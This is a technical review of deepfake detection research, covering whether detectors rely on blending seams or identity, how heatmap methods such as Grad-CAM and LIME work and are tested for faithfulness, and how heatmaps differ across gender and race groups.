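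Yermakov and colleagues first tested whether blending alone is enough to trigger a detector. In nine datasets, they replaced all the fakes with self-blended images made from the real videos. The detectors, trained on FF++, had not been trained on such images but still separated them from the originals, with mean AUCs between 0.906 and 0.976. FS-VFM, which is built on a network pretrained on faces without labels, scored lowest, and GenD scored highest. Since the self-blended images contain no generated face and no second person, neither a generator's pixel pattern nor identity can explain these scores. Poisson and Laplacian blending also triggered the detectors, so the sensitivity extends beyond alpha blending.

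In a second experiment with even simpler edits, the researchers cut out the face in 178 real Celeb-DF videos, brightened it and pasted it back. They brightened the whole frame in the comparison videos so that detectors couldn't rely on brightness alone. With a sharp edge around the face, GenD already had an AUC above 0.96 when the face was only 10% brighter. Two other recent detectors, Effort and ForAda, had AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.78 at 10%, and about 0.98 at 20%. When the researchers blurred the edge, GenD needed a brightness difference of about 60% to match its performance with a sharp one. FS-VFM was much less sensitive, and its AUC levelled off at about 0.75 with either kind of edge.

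These intervention tests show that the output of several detectors depends on seams, a kind of evidence that Dong and colleagues never obtained for identity. But a sharp outline around a brightened face is much cruder than the signals in a well-made deepfake, so the tests can't be used to estimate how much seams contribute to verdicts in ordinary use.

Yermakov and colleagues tried to train a detector to ignore blending seams. To a training set of 720 real and 2,880 fake videos from FF++, they added 720 self-blended images, labelled either "fake" or "real". The "real" label teaches the network not to treat blending as a sign of forgery. The mean AUC on 15 datasets was 0.893 without the extra images, 0.911 when they were labelled fake and 0.828 when they were labelled real.

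The drop of 6.5 points shows that blending matters. But an AUC of 0.828 is still far above chance, so the network either used other evidence or learned to distinguish self-blending from the blending in actual swaps. The mean fell only to 0.882 with Poisson blending and to 0.873 with Laplacian blending. The experiment therefore doesn't support the word "mainly".

The researchers also built a detector, BlenD, around the cue. They trained it on 25,000 real images and 25,000 self-blended ones, with no deepfakes. Its mean AUC on 15 datasets was 0.913, slightly above GenD's 0.904 and FS-VFM's 0.900. The validation set used to choose the final version did contain 4,474 fake videos, including some from the training and validation parts of collections that also appear in the tests. Even so, a detector trained only on blending performs about as well as detectors trained on real forgeries. Averaging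 its output with that of FS-VFM raised the mean AUC to 0.940, which suggests that the two use partly different evidence.

### Fakes without a seam

If detectors rely on blending seams, they should do badly on fakes made without pasting. Yermakov and colleagues compared six detectors on fakes from the DeepSpeak v2 dataset. For three methods that paste an altered region back into the frame, the average AUC was 0.898 on Diff2Lip, 0.807 on FaceFusion and 0.781 on LatentSync. For three methods that don't, it was 0.697 on HelloMeme, 0.684 on MEMO and 0.609 on LivePortrait. The detector BlenD had the widest spread, from 0.980 on Diff2Lip to 0.550 on LivePortrait.

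The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the six methods differ not only in pasting but also in their generators and in how much of the face they change. A cleaner comparison would use one generator to produce each fake twice, once with the face pasted back and once with the whole frame rendered together.

Results on entirely synthetic faces are harder to explain. A detector that responded only to seams should perform at chance on images with none. On the synthetic faces in the RedFace collection, BlenD had an AUC of 0.715, while GenD, Effort and ForAda had AUCs of 0.239, 0.297 and 0.304. Those three usually rated the synthetic face as more authentic than the real one, as would be expected if they relied on a misleading cue. The effect is far larger than the one Dong and colleagues found for their interaction score (0.444 to 0.495). The real photographs in RedFace may contain edges or compression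 patterns that resemble blending, but Yermakov and colleagues do not test this.

### Whether a seam is evidence or a shortcut

Yermakov and colleagues call blending a "compositing shortcut" in their paper's subtitle. A seam is a forgery artefact, because the forger's software leaves it, but it behaves like a shortcut when the data change. Detectors that rely on seams then flag retouched photographs as fake and miss fakes made without pasting.

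The disagreement goes away once the detector's task is defined precisely. A seam is direct evidence that someone pasted or edited part of the picture. It is only indirect evidence that the face is a deepfake, and its strength depends on how common innocent edits are among real images. Suppose seams appear in 90% of fakes and 1% of real photographs. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the image is fake by 90. If 30% of real photographs have seams because people often brighten or smooth faces before posting them, the factor drops to 3. The absence of a seam means little if many current fakes are made without one.

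Newer software may weaken the cue further. Duan and colleagues note that some face-swapping methods can generate the whole swapped face, which makes blending less necessary. But according to Yermakov and colleagues, most recent research datasets of manipulated faces still involve pasting.

Seams can also make a detector's error rates differ between demographic groups even if it has learned no demographic shortcut. If seams were more visible in one group, for instance because the mask often cut through a beard, a detector that responded only to seams could catch more fakes in that group. Retouching could similarly cause more false alarms in a group whose real photographs were retouched more often. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Yermakov and colleagues reports results by group, so these remain possibilities.

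### Where the two explanations differ

Much of the evidence fits both the identity and the blending-seam explanations. For example, when fakes are paired with their originals, the host's identity appears under both the real and fake labels, and the seam is one of the few remaining differences. The following comparisons better distinguish the two explanations.

| Change | If identity drives the output | If seams drive the output | Finding |
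|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten a real face and paste it back | Little effect | Output rises | Strong effect in three of four detectors |
| Train on self-blended images instead of the FF++ fakes | Better transfer, as identity no longer predicts the label | Similar transfer | Mean AUC of 0.876 instead of 0.888 |
| Make fakes without pasting | Effect depends on the faces | Detectors miss more fakes | Mean AUC of 0.61 to 0.70, against 0.78 to 0.90 with pasting |
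| Change the person but keep the seam | Output changes | No effect | Neither group ran this test |

The second row is the most informative, because FF++ is the dataset on which Dong and colleagues reported identity leakage. Replacing its fakes with self-blended images removes any link between identity and the label, but transfer did not improve. This result is not decisive, because the loss of genuine forgery traces could have cancelled out a gain from removing identity. On DeepSpeak v2, the same replacement raised the mean AUC on other datasets from 0.676 to 0.900. The network had evidently learned something from the original DeepSpeak v2 fakes that did not transfer, which could have been identity, the style of particular generators, or any other difference between the two classes.

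A detector can rely on both identity and blending seams, since its final score combines evidence from many features. The two explanations may also apply to different kinds of detector. Yermakov and colleagues adjusted only 106,000 of the 316 million parameters in their network, which leaves little capacity to memorise people. The older networks that Dong and colleagues studied may have been more prone to memorising them. The evidence for seams is currently stronger, because researchers have altered the seam and found that the detector's output changed. The evidence for identity consists of a probe, an ambiguous score and a remedy that changes several things at once.

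### When identity is legitimate evidence

Identity is a shortcut when a detector compares a face with the people in its training set, but it is proper evidence when the detector compares the face with authentic pictures of the person it is supposed to show. Duan and colleagues use identity in the second way. They train a face-recognition system on real photographs of a fixed set of people, such as a company's spokespeople, and flag a face when the system cannot identify it confidently. They treat an in-between identity as a sign of a swap, whereas Dong and colleagues regard it as a source of error.

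In *Protecting Celebrities from DeepFake with Identity Consistency Transformer*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2022) use a network that produces one description of identity for the inner face and another for the outer face in the same picture. A large distance between the two suggests a swap. They trained the network on real photographs with inner faces exchanged between people, without using deepfake software. Its AUC on Celeb-DF was 0.857.

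The method works better with reference pictures. The system finds the closest match to the inner face in a collection of authentic images and checks whether the outer face fits the same person. It then does the reverse, starting from the outer face. This raised the AUC on Celeb-DF to 0.944, and the average over five datasets from 0.870 to 0.963. However, the reference images came from the real videos in the test datasets, so some real test faces may have had near-duplicates in the collection. Results would probably be worse with older or less similar pictures. *Diff-ID* (2023) attributes weaknesses in this kind of comparison to variation in age, hairstyle, make-up and background, and tries to correct for it by aligning the pictures first.

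Comparing looks does not help against reenactment, where the face belongs to the person shown. *ID-Reveal* (Cozzolino, Rössler and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares how people move. For each frame, the system fits a 3D face model and records 62 numbers describing the face's shape, expression and pose. A second network turns the sequence into a description of how the person moves while talking. To stop this network from relying on looks, the researchers trained it against a generator that combines one person's appearance with another's expressions. All the training videos were real. To check a video, the system measures how far its description of the movement is from those of authentic footage of the same person.

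The researchers tested ID-Reveal on DFD and on reenactments they made from its videos, using reference footage from different settings than the video under test. At high quality, ID-Reveal had an AUC of 0.96 on swaps and 0.87 on reenactments. The winning entry in Facebook's detection challenge, trained on about 100,000 fakes, did slightly better on swaps (0.98) but worse on reenactments (0.77). Under heavy compression, its AUC fell to 0.67 on swaps and 0.47 on reenactments, while ID-Reveal's were 0.94 and 0.90. Compression destroys fine pixel traces such as seams much sooner than it hides the way someone moves.

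This kind of evidence is available only if we know who a video is supposed to show and have enough authentic footage of that person. That is realistic for politicians and celebrities. For a video of a stranger, a detector has to rely on the image alone.

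## How heatmaps of a detector are made and how far they can be trusted

When a detector's only input is an image, researchers usually use a heatmap to find which parts of the image matter. Heatmaps can be made in several ways, which can produce different maps for the same detector and the same face. A map is faithful if it marks the regions that the detector's output depends on. If a detector relied on the wall behind a speaker, a faithful map would highlight the wall, even though this would look like a mistake and an incorrect map that highlighted the mouth would look sensible.

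### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the most popular method for making heatmaps. It works on convolutional networks such as Xception, in which each layer turns the image into a stack of small grids called channels. Roughly, each channel responds to one kind of pattern, and the number in a cell (the activation) shows how strongly that pattern appears in that part of the image. Grad-CAM uses the last stack, where the patterns are most complex and the grids are smallest.

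Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, set out the calculation in two formulas. Let *l* be w · h + b, the network's output for "fake" before σ, and let A_k(i, j) be the activation of channel *k* in row *i* and column *j*. The gradient ∂l/∂A_k(i, j) is the rate at which *l* rises as that activation increases. Averaging the gradients over all *Z* cells of a channel gives the channel's weight:

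α_k = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂l/∂A_k(i, j)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

Software then enlarges this small grid to the size of the image and fills in the values between cells by interpolation.

In an invented example, the last layer has two channels of 2 by 2 cells.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
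| Channel 1, activation | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Channel 1, gradient | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Channel 2, activation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Channel 2, gradient | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Heatmap | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.25 for channel 2, so the top left cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2, and the bottom left cell gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0. The lower half of the finished map is blank. At the bottom left, evidence for and against "fake" cancels out. The bottom right has only evidence against "fake", which Grad-CAM discards.

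The averaging step also loses information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of breast scans, included a variant of Grad-CAM called HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of the channel's average gradient. In the example, the bottom left cell would then get 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.4, so a region that Grad-CAM leaves blank would show some heat.

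### What a coarse grid can resolve

Many networks reduce an image 224 pixels across to a final grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels. If the crop is 1.3 times the size of the face, as in the detector of Rössler and colleagues, the face is about 172 pixels wide and one cell covers almost a fifth of its width. Lips 60 pixels wide and 20 pixels high would then span about two cells, which would also contain the skin above and below the mouth. A seam along the edge of the lips, their colour and the texture of the surrounding skin would all contribute to the same few numbers. Enlarging the grid by interpolation cannot separate them, and it produces the smooth outline of a hot spot even when that outline follows the shape of the mouth.

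Sarridis and colleagues suggest enlarging the test images, for example to 512 by 512 pixels, if the network accepts them. With the same 32-fold reduction, this gives 16 by 16 cells, each about 8% of the face's width. This is reasonable for the classifiers they studied, which predict attributes such as gender. It is riskier for a deepfake detector because resizing alters an image's finest pixel patterns. The map may then show how the detector responds to an image in which the very traces it relies on have changed.

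### Attention and hidden regions

Some newer detectors use transformers, which cut the image into patches. In every layer, each patch takes in information from the others in proportion to a set of attention weights, and a summary token gathers information for the verdict. Attention rollout traces this flow back through the layers by multiplying the weights. If the summary token gives patch A a weight of 0.5 in the last layer, and patch A took 40% of its content from patch B in the layer before, then patch B gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by that route. Rollout adds up the values from all such routes.

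Poolpol and colleagues point out that an attention rollout map is the same for every possible verdict. It shows where the information in the summary token may have come from, but not whether the last layer used that information. Therefore, even if the map is bright wherever a demographic cue appears, it cannot show that the detector's output depends on that cue.

Other methods change parts of the image and record the network's output, without using its internal workings. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues, 2024) compared four of them with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM.

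| Method | What it changes | How it calculates importance |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Replaces random sets of image segments with the image's average colour | Fits a linear model that predicts the output from which segments are visible, and uses its coefficients |
| SHAP | Blurs random sets of regions | Estimates each region's Shapley value (its average contribution) |
| RISE | Blacks out random parts of the image | Averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the output high |
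| SOBOL | Blurs the cells of a grid by varying amounts | Estimates how much of the variation in the output each cell causes, alone or together with others |

These methods run the detector many times for each picture. Tsigos and colleagues used 2,000 altered versions for LIME and 4,000 for RISE. But the methods work on any detector, including commercial ones whose internal workings are secret.

### Heat for "fake" and heat for "real"

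A heatmap explains one output, and the maps for "fake" and "real" can look completely different. If a detector has a single output, the score for "real" is −*l*, so every Grad-CAM weight changes sign. In the 2 by 2 example, the heatmap for "real" would be blank except at the bottom right, the only place where Grad-CAM discarded a negative value from the map for "fake".

Researchers can compare the map for "fake" with the manipulation mask, because a face swap leaves traces in particular places. The map for "real" may have nothing to locate, because an authentic photograph need not contain any region that proves it is authentic. Suppose a detector responds only to seams, and w · h + b is −3 when there are none. The score is 0.05 and the verdict is "real", but this verdict comes from the constant *b*, which has no location in the image. Even tiny, meaningless values can produce a vivid spot,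 because software usually rescales each map to give its highest value the brightest colour.

Tsigos and colleagues similarly object that a heatmap for "real" marks only some regions as unmanipulated, although the whole image is. If these heatmaps consistently highlight the same place, the detector may have learned something that the real training images share, such as a type of camera noise, but this could equally be a shortcut. The most useful heatmaps for research on shortcuts are those that show why the detector wrongly flagged a real face as fake. These images contain no trace of a deepfake, so the detector must have responded to something else.

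### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only which regions of an image the detector's output is sensitive to, not which properties of those regions matter. Heat on the lips could come from a forgery artefact, such as a mismatch between mouth movements and speech or a seam around the mouth, or from a demographic cue, such as lipstick or lip shape.

Sarridis and colleagues trained two gender classifiers on data with known shortcuts. In one training set, 99% of the women and 1% of the men wore lipstick. In the other, gender was just as strongly linked to smiling. The heatmaps were hottest on the lips for the lipstick classifier and on the mouth for the smiling classifier, so it would be very hard to tell from the heatmaps alone which classifier had learned to use lipstick and which had learned to use smiling.

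To narrow the possibilities, the researchers also show the small image patches with the most heat in each region. If these patches all show smiles, smiling becomes a plausible explanation. But a patch that contains a smile also contains teeth, lip colour and skin, so someone still has to guess which of these the network uses, and testing that guess requires an intervention.

### Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

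A simple test of a heatmap's faithfulness is to delete the regions it marks and see whether the detector's output falls. Gowrisankar and Thing (2024), whose work Tsigos and colleagues summarise, found that this test can fail with deepfake detectors. Blanking the marked regions, filling them with random values or blurring them distorted the faces and sometimes made the detector better at recognising fakes. Yermakov and colleagues triggered several detectors by pasting a brightened face back into its own frame, and the sharp edges of a blacked-out square can have the same effect. The same objection applies to LIME, SHAP, RISE and SOBOL, which all work by hiding regions.

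The way image patches are deleted can greatly change how faithful a heatmap appears. Poolpol and colleagues removed patches of breast scans in the order given by Grad-CAM and measured the classifier's average confidence as they did so, with a lower average indicating a more faithful map. When they painted the patches black, the average was 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for patches removed in random order. When they left the pixels unchanged but stopped the network from attending to the patches, the average was 0.336 in Grad-CAM order and 0.512 in random order. The maps seem almost worthless by the first test and quite informative by the second.

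Gowrisankar and Thing instead alter the marked regions with faint noise designed to push the detector towards "real". They make a heatmap for a real frame that the detector has classified correctly, then add the noise to the marked regions in the matching fake. The more often this changes the detector's classification, the better they rate the heatmap. Tsigos and colleagues simplified the test by using a heatmap of the fake itself, which removes the need for a matching real frame. They divided each fake into segments, added noise to the three that the heatmap marked most strongly, and measured how often the detector still recognised the fake.

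Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris later used similar noise to make the heatmaps themselves, in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025). They first add noise to a copy of the whole fake so that the detector classifies the copy as real. LIME normally fills a segment with a flat colour, but their version replaces it with the same segment from the noisy copy. The altered picture still looks like the original, with no blank or blurred areas.

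Both papers used the same detector and 1,270 fake frames for each of the four FF++ methods. Before any attack, the detector's accuracy averaged 0.97. The table gives its average accuracy after an attack on the three segments with the most heat, so a lower figure indicates a better heatmap.

| Heatmap method | Standard version | With segments from the noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.26 |
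| SOBOL | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | Not applicable |
| RISE | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The change helped LIME and SHAP on all four forgery methods and SOBOL on three. RISE improved on two and got worse on the other two. The main drawback is computing time, which rose from 4.4 to 20.8 seconds per image for LIME.

This ranking may not hold in general, because the test attacks the same kind of segments that LIME uses to build its maps. That gives LIME an advantage over methods whose maps are smooth or follow a square grid. Neither paper includes an attack on three randomly chosen segments, so we don't know how much of the drop an attack on any three segments would cause. The improved versions may also score better because they make their maps in a similar way to how the test attacks the image. Tsigos and colleagues argue that the two processes don't overlap, because the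 map-making adds noise to the whole image and the test adds it only to selected segments. But both look for noise that fools the same detector, and the places where noise works best may not be those that normally decide the verdict.

The ranking also depends on the version of the test. On a smaller sample of DeepFakes frames, attacks guided by LIME reduced the detector's accuracy to 0.10 in Tsigos and colleagues' version, the best result of the five methods, but only to 0.37 in Gowrisankar and Thing's, the worst. The first version tests the map for "fake" on a fake and the second tests the map for "real" on a real face, and a method can be good at one kind of map and poor at the other.

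Tsigos and colleagues also judged some maps by eye and criticised RISE for highlighting unmanipulated parts of the face. This criticism is fair only if the detector relies on the manipulated parts. If the detector has learned a shortcut, a faithful map should highlight other parts of the image.

### Heatmaps of a detector that is failing

Heatmaps may be least reliable when a detector performs badly. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) measured how faithful Grad-CAM heatmaps were on fakes from 20 generators. He divided each image into 64 patches, removed them one at a time, and calculated the rank correlation between each patch's heat and how much its removal changed the detector's score. A value of 1 means the two rankings match, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Across the 20 generators, faithfulness rose with the detector's AUC, with a correlation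 of 0.94. Grad-CAM predicted the effect of removing a patch on face swaps that the detector recognised well, but heat and effect were unrelated on generators where the detector was near chance.

Biswas used ranks because his initial analysis, with ordinary deletion curves, was misleading and put the generators in the opposite order. A good detector gives fakes scores so close to 1 that deleting a patch hardly changes them. Ranks avoid this problem, but the test still removes patches, so Gowrisankar and Thing's objection applies.

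The type of forgery may also explain part of the correlation. The detector was trained on face swaps, and its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.95 on swaps but between 0.43 and 0.77 on entirely synthetic faces. The seam in a swapped face is concentrated in a few patches, so removing one can change the score. The traces in a synthetic face may be spread over the whole image, so that no single patch matters much and the ranking is mostly noise. The test could then give a low correlation even if the heatmap were reasonable.

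Poolpol and colleagues argue that a good explanation method should be faithful even when the classifier performs poorly, because a wrong answer also results from some calculation. If Biswas's result holds, Grad-CAM fails this requirement. Demographic shortcuts do the most damage on new data, where they lower the AUC, so the heatmaps would be least trustworthy when researchers studying these shortcuts most need them.

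A more basic check is whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot be explaining the trained network and may only be tracing the outlines in the picture. They also varied the training labels, and found that some heatmap methods could be insensitive to the weights or the labels. The check is particularly useful for deepfake detectors because they receive crops with the face in the middle, so a map that always highlights the middle looks plausible.

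John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, ran the check on a network for face tasks. Their maps became more disordered as they randomised one, two, three and then four layers, so the method passed. Passing shows only that the maps depend on the network's weights, and they could still mark the wrong regions. Biswas did not run this check.

### From single pictures to data

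A few heatmaps prove little, because researchers can choose striking examples and because the highlighted areas shift with pose and lighting. John and colleagues solve the second problem by transferring each map to a neutral, front-facing face. To make a map, they cover a square of 15 by 15 pixels, record how far the network's confidence falls, and repeat this across the face. They then use a 3D face model to match each point to the corresponding point on the neutral face. They correct for points that they covered more often than others and average the maps of many people. The pattern is visible after 100 images and hardly changes after 1,000.

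The averaged heatmap for a network trained to classify gender was brightest at the corners of the eyes. John and colleagues had expected it to highlight the jaw, cheeks and mouth, and they suspected that the network had learned to recognise eye make-up from its training pictures of celebrities. They tested this on a few pictures of people with and without make-up. The network's confidence that a man was male fell when he wore make-up, sometimes enough to change its classification. The evidence that make-up mattered comes from this comparison rather than from the heatmap, though the sample is small and the pictures may have differed in other ways.

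Averaging heatmaps can hide differences between faces. If a detector used the eyebrows in half of all faces and the mouth in the other half, the averaged map would look the same as for a detector that used both in every face. Finding a difference between groups therefore requires a separate average for each group. The method also covers parts of the face with dark squares, whose edges could cause problems with deepfake detectors. John and colleagues did not test it on any deepfake detectors.

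Sarridis and colleagues instead reduce each map to 19 numbers, one for each facial region or accessory, such as the nose, upper lip, hair or a hat. A separate program outlines the regions, and each region's score is its total heat divided by its number of pixels. They average each region's score over all the pictures in which it appears. Dividing by area stops large regions from dominating, but it favours small ones. An earring of 20 pixels with a total heat of 16 scores 0.8, while 8,000 pixels of skin with a hundred times as much heat score only 0.2.

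Sarridis and colleagues tested this scoring on 12 classifiers, each trained with a known shortcut, such as lipstick or blond hair. The region containing the shortcut had an average rank of 2.25. The worst result was for a classifier in which glasses predicted gender: the glasses ranked sixth, behind areas such as the eyes, eyebrows and nose. With a coarse grid, heat caused by glasses can easily spread to the eyes behind them, but the network may also have relied on the eyes themselves. They acknowledge that a strong correlation in the training data does not guarantee that a network uses it, so it is not certain that the shortcut region should rank first. They did not apply the method to deepfake detectors.

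In *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) studied CapsuleForensics, a deepfake detector that its developers had trained on FF++. They took one face from each video, usually the one with the most extreme score, and marked the 10% of pixels that mattered most according to Integrated Gradients. This method adds up the gradient for each pixel as the picture gradually emerges from a blank image. Three co-authors independently noted where the marked pixels lay, choosing from six categories: eyes, nose, mouth, face boundary, background and no discernible feature. A category counted if at least two of them chose it.

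They first annotated 30 faces for each of the four possible outcomes: fakes caught, fakes missed, real faces passed and real faces flagged. Only the last three annotation categories differed in frequency between outcomes, so they used only these to annotate 100 faces per outcome. They then compared the outcomes with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

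| Comparison | Category | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "fake" against verdict "real" | Background | 0.216 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Verdict "fake" against verdict "real" | No discernible feature | 2.579 | 0.031 |
| Real faces passed against all other outcomes | Face boundary | 2.627 | 0.002 |

The odds of a category are the number of maps that have it divided by the number that don't, and the odds ratio compares these odds between two sets of maps. Pu and colleagues conclude from the first row that if a forger added relevant features to the background, the detector would be about 4.6 times (1/0.216) as likely to label the image as real. This misreads the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. If half of the maps for "real" verdicts had heat in the background, an odds ratio of 0.216 would mean that about 18% of the maps for "fake" verdicts had it. In this balanced sample, a face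 with heat in the background would then be about twice as likely to have the verdict "real" as a face without it. The correlation also doesn't show that changing the background would change the verdict, because the heat comes from the detector's calculation and a forger can't add it to the picture.

Their procedure is still much better than relying on a few selected pictures, because it has several annotators, a rule for disagreements and a statistical test. Its weakness for studying demographic cues is that it drops the eyes, nose and mouth early, and these are the regions where heatmaps in later work differ by gender and race. With 30 faces per outcome, only large differences would have been visible.

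### Whether the tools work equally well for men and women

If a heatmap method were more faithful for one group than for another, the maps could differ by group even when the detector treated everyone the same. Huber, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?*, investigated this in face presentation attack detection, a related task of detecting when someone uses a photograph, a screen or a mask to fool a face-recognition system. They trained one detector on both men and women, one only on men and one only on women, and made heatmaps with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

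They blacked out the hottest 5% of pixels, then 10%, and so on up to 30%, and plotted the detector's error rate. If the maps are faithful, errors should rise quickly and the area under the curve should be large. In the reverse test, they started from a black image and restored the same pixels, so errors should fall quickly and the area should be small. Before comparing the areas, they shifted the women's curve to start at the same error rate as the men's.

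The areas for men and women differed by 0.005 to 0.015, or 5% to 18% of the men's figure. The gaps were generally smaller for the detector trained on both genders. Huber and colleagues conclude that the tools are biased by gender, but they report no significance test, and the deletion test and its reverse often give opposite results about which gender has the better maps. With Grad-CAM and the detector trained on both genders, the area was larger for women in both the deletion test (0.109 against 0.104 for men) and the reverse test (0.059 against 0.052), which suggests better maps for women in the first test and worse maps in the second.

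Both results would make sense if the detector made more errors on women's pictures whenever much of the image was black, whichever pixels were missing. The difference would then come from the detector or the pictures, not from the heatmaps. Shifting the curves to a common starting point does not correct for this. Blacking out the same number of randomly chosen pixels would show how quickly errors increase for each gender without any heatmap. Only a gender gap larger than the one found with random pixels would point to the heatmap tool.

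## What heatmaps show when faces are sorted by gender and race

Cheng and colleagues compared heatmaps for six groups (Asian, Black and white men and women) in two datasets, using a detector trained on FF++ without any fairness measure. The heat fell more on the lips in men and more on the upper face in women. Racial differences within each gender were subtler. For example, heat appeared more often on the nose in Black men, and white men had more heat on the left side of the lips. After the researchers retrained the detector with their fairness method, the heat covered broader areas and looked alike in all groups, which they took as a sign that the detector had become insensitive to demographic attributes.

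In 2022, Nadimpalli and Rattani found a different contrast with a detector trained on GBDF, their gender-balanced dataset. On real faces, the heat was strongest on the cheeks for women and around the eyes for men. On fakes, it covered the whole face for women and the mouth and cheeks for men.

Both studies found heat around the mouth on men's faces, at least on fakes. But on real faces, Nadimpalli and Rattani found heat in the upper face for men, where Cheng and colleagues found it for women. Detectors therefore don't seem to share one region for men and another for women. The pattern must depend at least partly on the network, the training data or the pictures chosen.

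Three papers from 2026 use heatmaps mainly to show that a new training method works. *FairReL* compares its detector with Effort, the CLIP-based detector it builds on. FairReL's maps are more consistent across groups and stay on the centre of the face, with less heat on the hair and background. *FairForensics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines two earlier detectors trained for fairness and finds that their heat falls on the background or small-scale texture, in a "relatively similar" way for all groups. The FairForensics detector responds to the eyes, mouth, outline of the face and areas that move with expression.

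Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, sorted faces by gender and skin tone. For two existing detectors, the heatmaps highlighted broad areas of skin on real faces in every group. For their own detector, the heatmaps highlighted a narrow band at the mouth on real faces and a small round spot between the nose and mouth on fakes. This pattern was similar in all six groups and reappeared when they sampled new images.

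| Study | Detectors shown | Training data | Heatmap method | Faces shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One detector, with and without fairness training | FF++ | Not named | Six groups from two datasets, "non-cherry-picked" |
| Nadimpalli and Rattani | EfficientNet V2-L | GBDF | Grad-CAM | Random examples of real and fake faces |
| *FairReL* | Effort and FairReL | FF++ | Grad-CAM | 12, one per group from each of two datasets |
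| Zhang and colleagues | Two earlier fairness-trained detectors and their own | GenFace, balanced by sex, age and race | Not named | Examples from several groups |
| Ezeakunne and colleagues | EfficientNet-B4, two fairness-trained detectors and their own | AI-Face | Grad-CAM | 12, one real and one fake per group |

All five studies compare the maps by eye. None reports how much heat falls on each part of the face or averages the maps within a group.

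Researchers also disagree about whether similar heatmaps are a good result. Cheng and colleagues and *FairReL* treat them as a success, because a detector that ignores demographic cues should rely on the same regions in every face. Zhang and colleagues found similar maps in the detectors they criticise, and praise their own for responding to more varied regions. They describe the eyes and mouth as less dependent on demographic appearance. Yet the corners of the eyes were the hottest area in heatmaps of the gender classifier that John and colleagues studied, apparently because of make-up.

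### From different maps to a shortcut

Heatmaps may differ between demographic groups for reasons other than a demographic shortcut, and these have to be ruled out before concluding that a detector uses one. In GBDF, the highlighted regions still differed by gender after the data was balanced by gender. If the balancing removed the link between gender and the label "fake", the detector had little reason to learn gender as a shortcut, and the remaining differences probably have another cause.

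This argument has two gaps. GBDF balances only the total number of videos per gender, so gender may still correlate with whether a video is real or fake. Nadimpalli and Rattani also show no heatmaps for the same network trained on FF++, so readers can't tell whether balancing brought the regions highlighted for each gender closer together.

The detector's error rates were nearly equal for men and women, so whatever made their heatmaps differ had little effect on how often it was wrong. On GBDF's test videos, its equal error rate was 5.0% for men and 5.4% for women. At the threshold the researchers used, it flagged 14.9% of real male faces and 15.9% of real female faces as fake.

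The manipulation method may explain why the heatmaps differ between fake images of men and women. NeuralTextures, one of the reenactment methods in FF++, alters only the mouth region, while a face swap replaces most of the face. GBDF contains both kinds of fake. If the random draw happened to pick reenactments of men and swaps of women, a detector that responded only to traces of forgery would produce heat at the mouth for men and over the whole face for women. Nadimpalli and Rattani say that their results depended on the generation technique, but they don't break the heatmaps down by technique.

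The same forgery method can also leave traces in different places on different people. The edge of a swap mask may cut through a beard on one face and cross smooth skin on another. *FairReL* correctly calls hair a subgroup-correlated area, but heat on the hair could mean either that the detector uses hair length as a sign of gender or that it has found a mismatch between the host's hair and the inserted face.

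Real faces contain no such traces, so this explanation cannot account for the heat on women's cheeks and men's eyes. But if a detector flags about 15% of real faces, a handful of random examples will sometimes include a flagged one. If each map explains the detector's verdict, the maps for a flagged face and an unflagged face can differ just because they explain different outputs.

Foundation smooths the texture of the cheeks, lipstick sharpens the edge of the lips, and a beard covers the lower face with fine detail. Each can change where a forgery trace shows or where the detector finds something that resembles one. Nadimpalli and Rattani cite research on face recognition that attributes women's higher error rates to make-up, hairstyles that cover part of the face, and smaller differences between women's faces. It is not yet known whether the same factors affect deepfake detectors.

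This explanation does not rule out a shortcut. Lipstick might only make a seam around the mouth easier to see, or it might raise the detector's score for an authentic photograph. Heat at the lips is consistent with both.

Viewers name the region under a coloured patch on a face, but the patch often comes from a coarse grid. Cheng and colleagues fed their detectors images 224 pixels across. If their maps came from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, heat on "the left side of the lips" would amount to a difference of about one cell. A crop that reached 16 pixels higher to include more hair would move every facial feature down by half a cell, which could shift the heat from one named region to the next. If crops differ systematically between men and women, the maps will differ too.

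Nadimpalli and Rattani aligned the faces before resizing them, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because faces with the same eye position can still differ in length and in the height of the mouth.

The left-right difference is also an odd sign of race, because skin tone and lip shape are much the same on both sides of a face. A turned head or lighting from one side affects the two halves differently.

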